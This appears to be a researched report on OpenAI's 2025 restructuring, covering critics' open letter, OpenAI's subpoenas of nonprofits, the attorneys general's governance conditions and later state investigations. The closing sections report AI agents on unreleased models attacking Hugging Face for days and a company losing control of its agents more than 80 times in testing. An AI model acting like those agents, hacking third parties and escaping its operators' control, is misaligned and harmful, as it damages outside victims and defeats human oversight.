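On 4 August the Midas Project and other critics published an open letter asking OpenAI for more transparency. Field credits the Midas Project with organizing it, but Encode (2025), an advocacy group that took part, says that Not For Private Gain and EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the California petition, shared the work. More than 100 prominent people and groups signed at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, the actor Stephen Fry, the former OpenAI director Helen Toner and nine former OpenAI team members. The letter later passed 10,000 signatures.

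The letter put seven questions to OpenAI:

- Would it still have a legal duty to put the mission first?
- Would the restructuring disempower the nonprofit?
- Did the nonprofit's directors have financial conflicts of interest?
- What would happen to the profit caps?
- Would OpenAI commercialize AGI?
- Would it keep its commitment to the Charter?
- What did the nonprofit's operating agreement with its for-profit subsidiary provide?

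Several of these questions cover the same ground as the archive, but Not For Private Gain had raised most of them in the spring. The letter's main novelty was that it allied the petitioners with Not For Private Gain. The two had wanted nearly opposite remedies in April, but they could agree that OpenAI should explain its plans, and neither had to give up its own remedy to ask for information.

The letter does not seem to have produced much information. In November, after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its profit caps, and cited the letter as evidence that the public lacked the facts needed to judge the company.

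### The subpoenas

On 19 August, fifteen days after the letter, OpenAI had two 15-page subpoenas (legal demands for documents) served at Johnston's home, one for the Midas Project and one for him personally. The subpoenas were part of Musk's lawsuit, though neither Johnston nor the Midas Project was a party to it. At least six other nonprofits reported receiving subpoenas: Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

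OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the Midas Project, when, and how much each donor gave. It also asked for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that this request included the group's communications with journalists. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* reported that Johnston recalled OpenAI asking the group to identify every former employee and congressional office it had spoken to. Compliance could have exposed the archive's confidential sources and private information about people who signed the August letter.

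Some other demands had even less to do with Musk. Encode had to produce its communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law it had worked on. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about AB 501, a bill that might have barred OpenAI from converting to a for-profit.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, defended the subpoenas in October. Musk, a competitor, was suing OpenAI, and in its April counterclaims OpenAI (2025) had accused him of making it "his project to take down OpenAI". Encode had filed a brief against the restructuring in that case. Kwon wrote that the other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring, and that Musk could in theory be backing them. He added that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, had never taken money from Musk or spoken with him, and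 would have said so if OpenAI had asked.

Several recipients told NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that they regarded the subpoenas as intimidation. OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, and Johnston told Field that he didn't mind that question but objected to everything else. He noted that his group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, and warned that small groups would face large legal bills whether they complied or fought. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said her organization had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's own mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't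 seem great".

These objections make a persuasive case that the demands were too broad. They do not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, since lawyers in large commercial cases often ask for far more than they need. Grimmelmann said such tactics might suit a dispute between two big companies, but thought them oppressive when used against nonprofits.

OpenAI seems to have gained little from the subpoenas. The court had allowed it to look into Musk's attempt to buy the company, but said in August that it was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on 29 August that a magistrate judge had blocked further inquiries into the bid for the time being. Still, the Future of Life Institute received a subpoena on 2 October. Encode formally objected and declined to hand over documents, according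 to *OpenAI #15* (thezvi). Johnston's lawyer told him that he did not have to produce everything, and as of October he had not. In May 2026, the jury in Musk's case found only that he had sued too late, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026), so the verdict did not depend on who had paid OpenAI's critics.

The Midas Project still suffered for it. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer refused him, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field.

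The subpoenas are good evidence that OpenAI had noticed the Midas Project, but weaker evidence that the archive was the reason. The Tech Oversight Project also published the archive but had not reported receiving a subpoena by 20 October, and several groups that had no part in the archive did receive one. Opposition to the restructuring, the reason Kwon gave, better explains who received subpoenas. The August letter may have drawn OpenAI's attention to some of these groups.

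Neither attorney general was a party to Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI's lawyers did not need their agreement to subpoena documents from its critics. The subpoenas therefore do not show whether Bonta or Jennings had read the archive or cared about it. OpenAI may not have known how widely the Midas Project's work had circulated, since it asked which congressional offices Johnston had spoken to.

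## What did the attorneys general decide, and did the archive influence them?

Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed its restructuring. Each official agreed not to oppose the plan if OpenAI kept a list of commitments, but neither endorsed it. The two lists are nearly the same.

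### How the conditions work

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC through Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint directors. The California Department of Justice's memorandum keeps the consent rights that OpenAI had outlined in May and requires the nonprofit's written consent for any new class of shares that votes on directors. Because Class N is separate from the nonprofit's ordinary shares, the nonprofit could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

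The nonprofit can dismiss directors, but according to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote. Investors can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or two directors on a board of eight. They would find such a vote hard to win because the nonprofit owns 26 percent of the shares, so holders of about nine-tenths of the rest would have to vote for removal. The nonprofit would also choose the replacements.

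The biggest change from the May plan concerns safety. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. When deciding whether to delay a lucrative model for two months of safety tests, they could have weighed the lost revenue under the May plan, but now they may not. They can still balance the mission against profit on other matters, such as whether to lobby against a bill. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule doesn't cover such decisions. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* noted that OpenAI's old operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in general, not only on safety and security.

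The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can enforce this rule. It oversees safety while OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. He can attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

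The committee already had this authority under a board resolution of September 2024, which OpenAI had not published. The attorneys general kept the committee inside the nonprofit and made its powers harder to weaken. Not For Private Gain questioned whether part-time directors could check a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that he expected the committee to play a "pretty active role" but that much would depend on its members and their ties to OpenAI (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, reprinted by LAist).

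OpenAI also agreed to regular supervision. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum does not let him veto the change, but the notice would give him time to go to court. His promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information.

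### The nonprofit's stake

The nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion, or 26 percent of a company valued at roughly $500 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent. In January 2025 the Financial Times had reported that the nonprofit might get about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this would be about 19 percent of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, but only 9 percent at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was reportedly already seeking in a new funding round.

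The nonprofit's percentage share therefore grew proportionally much less than its dollar value. At the October 2025 valuation, a stake of 9 to 19 percent would have been worth about $45 billion to $95 billion. The larger share accounts for roughly $35 billion to $85 billion of the increase in dollar value, and OpenAI's higher valuation accounts for the rest.

In return, the nonprofit lost its right to all profits above the caps. OpenAI gave it a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but did not disclose how many shares. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed over caution. Nobody outside OpenAI could fully judge the exchange without knowing the terms of the warrant and the old caps.

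The nonprofit would lose the most if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* uses the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to describe a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion, more than sixty times its value in October 2025. Under the caps, most of that would have gone to the nonprofit and less than one percent to Microsoft. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. The scenario is very speculative, but the caps existed for scenarios like it. The Midas Project, which had campaigned to keep the caps, said OpenAI might be one of "the worst financially performing nonprofits in history".

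### Verdicts on the settlement

Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, though "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". It most valued the safety rule and the committee's power to halt releases. Todor Markov, one of the former employees behind the April 2025 brief, told Obsolete that the result was better than he had expected. He noted that the nonprofit's directors still owed a duty to the mission, so the attorneys general could still enforce that duty.

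Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was much harsher. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, he called the deal an attempt "to entrench the status quo", with the nonprofit at the company's "beck and call". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported that he also called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. More money would not have answered this objection, since Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had already urged the two officials to reject a $100 billion stake.

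Members of EyesOnOpenAI agreed with Weissman. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The attorneys general had required only that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity thought the company still controlled the nonprofit that was meant to oversee it.

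These verdicts differ partly because the critics compared the deal with different things. Not For Private Gain compared it mainly with the December plan, which would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder. Weissman wanted a charity that ran its company. The board's best-known attempt to assert itself, firing Altman in 2023, had failed within days. The nonprofit's new powers are real, but its directors have to be willing to use them against a company that most of them also direct.

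Bret Taylor said the nonprofit "remains in control" and now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He said it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting against AI risks, but gave no timetable.

Obsolete argued that politics explained the result better than the law did. Legal experts had told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to prove the change would advance its mission. California's memorandum relies on the deal being financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit, and contains no finding that the deal advances the mission. OpenAI also had economic leverage. Executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that it would not threaten to do so. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's headquarters stay in the state.

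### Evidence of the archive's influence

California's memorandum and the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement don't mention The OpenAI Files. They also don't mention the California petition or the Not For Private Gain letters, so the omission doesn't show that the archive mattered less than those did. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that OpenAI's renewed commitment to its Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain had pressed for that commitment in April, two months before the archive appeared.

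The archive came too late to influence some of the outcome. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control six weeks before the archive was published, and by then both states had been investigating for months. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings had focused on the priority of the mission and on the nonprofit's control and fair treatment since her review began in October 2024. She had an interest in making her work look consistent, but the account is plausible because these are obvious concerns for an official who supervises charities. The archive could still have influenced what the states settled between 18 June and 27 October, including the safety rule and the system of notice and meetings.

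If it did, the final terms might resemble its proposals. The table compares them and shows who had made similar requests before.

| Reform the archive proposed | Outcome in October 2025 | Who had asked earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the profit caps | Rejected: OpenAI removed them | Not For Private Gain, April 2025 |
| Put the mission first | Granted only on safety and security | Not For Private Gain, April and May 2025 |
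| Strengthen oversight of OpenAI's commitments | Partly granted: safety committee, notice, meetings and annual public reports | Not For Private Gain, April and May 2025 |
| Vet leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest | Mostly not granted: conflict policies and annual training, but no outside vetting | Public Citizen, 2024; Not For Private Gain, April 2025 |

The archive contributed most on directors' conflicts of interest, but the attorneys general obtained little on that issue. They required a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent but let the board decide who was independent. Obsolete used the archive's research to check whether the board met that requirement. If business ties disqualify Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, and Altman is excluded as chief executive, only four of the eight directors are independent, one short of a majority. A stricter definition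 of independence would have been the most likely sign that the archive had shaped the terms.

The attorneys general also had other reasons to act. Jennings had hired Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction, and both offices could question OpenAI directly. The spring letters and petition had given them detailed legal arguments. Musk's suit had made internal documents public and had yet to go to trial. OpenAI's nonprofit commission had been collecting proposals for its charitable work, although this probably affected OpenAI's grant plans more than the rules for its directors.

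The best-documented influence on the attorneys general after June was concern about children's safety. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had coached him on how to kill himself. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported that Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, in the first week of September, then wrote to the company about "serious concerns" over children's safety. WJBC quoted passages in which they called recent deaths "unacceptable" and connected safety to their continuing talks about the restructuring. Seven weeks later, OpenAI agreed in the memorandum to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers. The two officials had themselves explained why they wanted more attention to safety, but no comparable evidence connects them to the archive.

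The archive could still have had an indirect effect, but no public evidence links it to a particular condition. A reporter might have used it to question one of the attorneys general, or an ally might have cited it in a submission that led to a new condition. Journalists covered it in June, and its publishers worked with the other campaigners on the August letter. But the known citations of it on directors' conflicts, by Obsolete on 28 October and by Not For Private Gain in November, came too late to affect the terms. When Not For Private Gain thanked those who had improved the outcome, it named the signatories of its April letter, EyesOnOpenAI, the former employees and the attorneys general, and thanked other public advocates only as a group.

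### What the states have done since

In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to reopen the agreement. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), Aguilar said that evidence from Musk's trial suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. That accusation mattered because Bonta's promise not to object depended on full disclosure. The coalition also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public. After the verdict, it wrote again and asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip company, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). In July, his office confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, according to a Fortune commentary, but that alone does not show that the coalition's complaints were the reason.

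OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta opened an investigation into the attack in September and then served a subpoena. On 2 November, Baker reported that Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena. That subpoena alone does not mean Jennings believes OpenAI broke its 2025 commitments.

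California sued on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

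Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses that have never been charities. The complaint's introduction does not mention the 2025 memorandum. Bonta named as defendants both the PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that California had relied on to keep the company safe.

The case also bears on how well the 2025 conditions work. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigations and answering his subpoenas with little beyond public information. If he is right, a year of promised meetings did not give his office the information it needed. The safety committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have prevented the attack, because the agents ran on experimental, unreleased models. But the committee also oversees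 safety and can require precautions during development, so it could have ordered tighter controls on the tests if it had known how weak the existing ones were.
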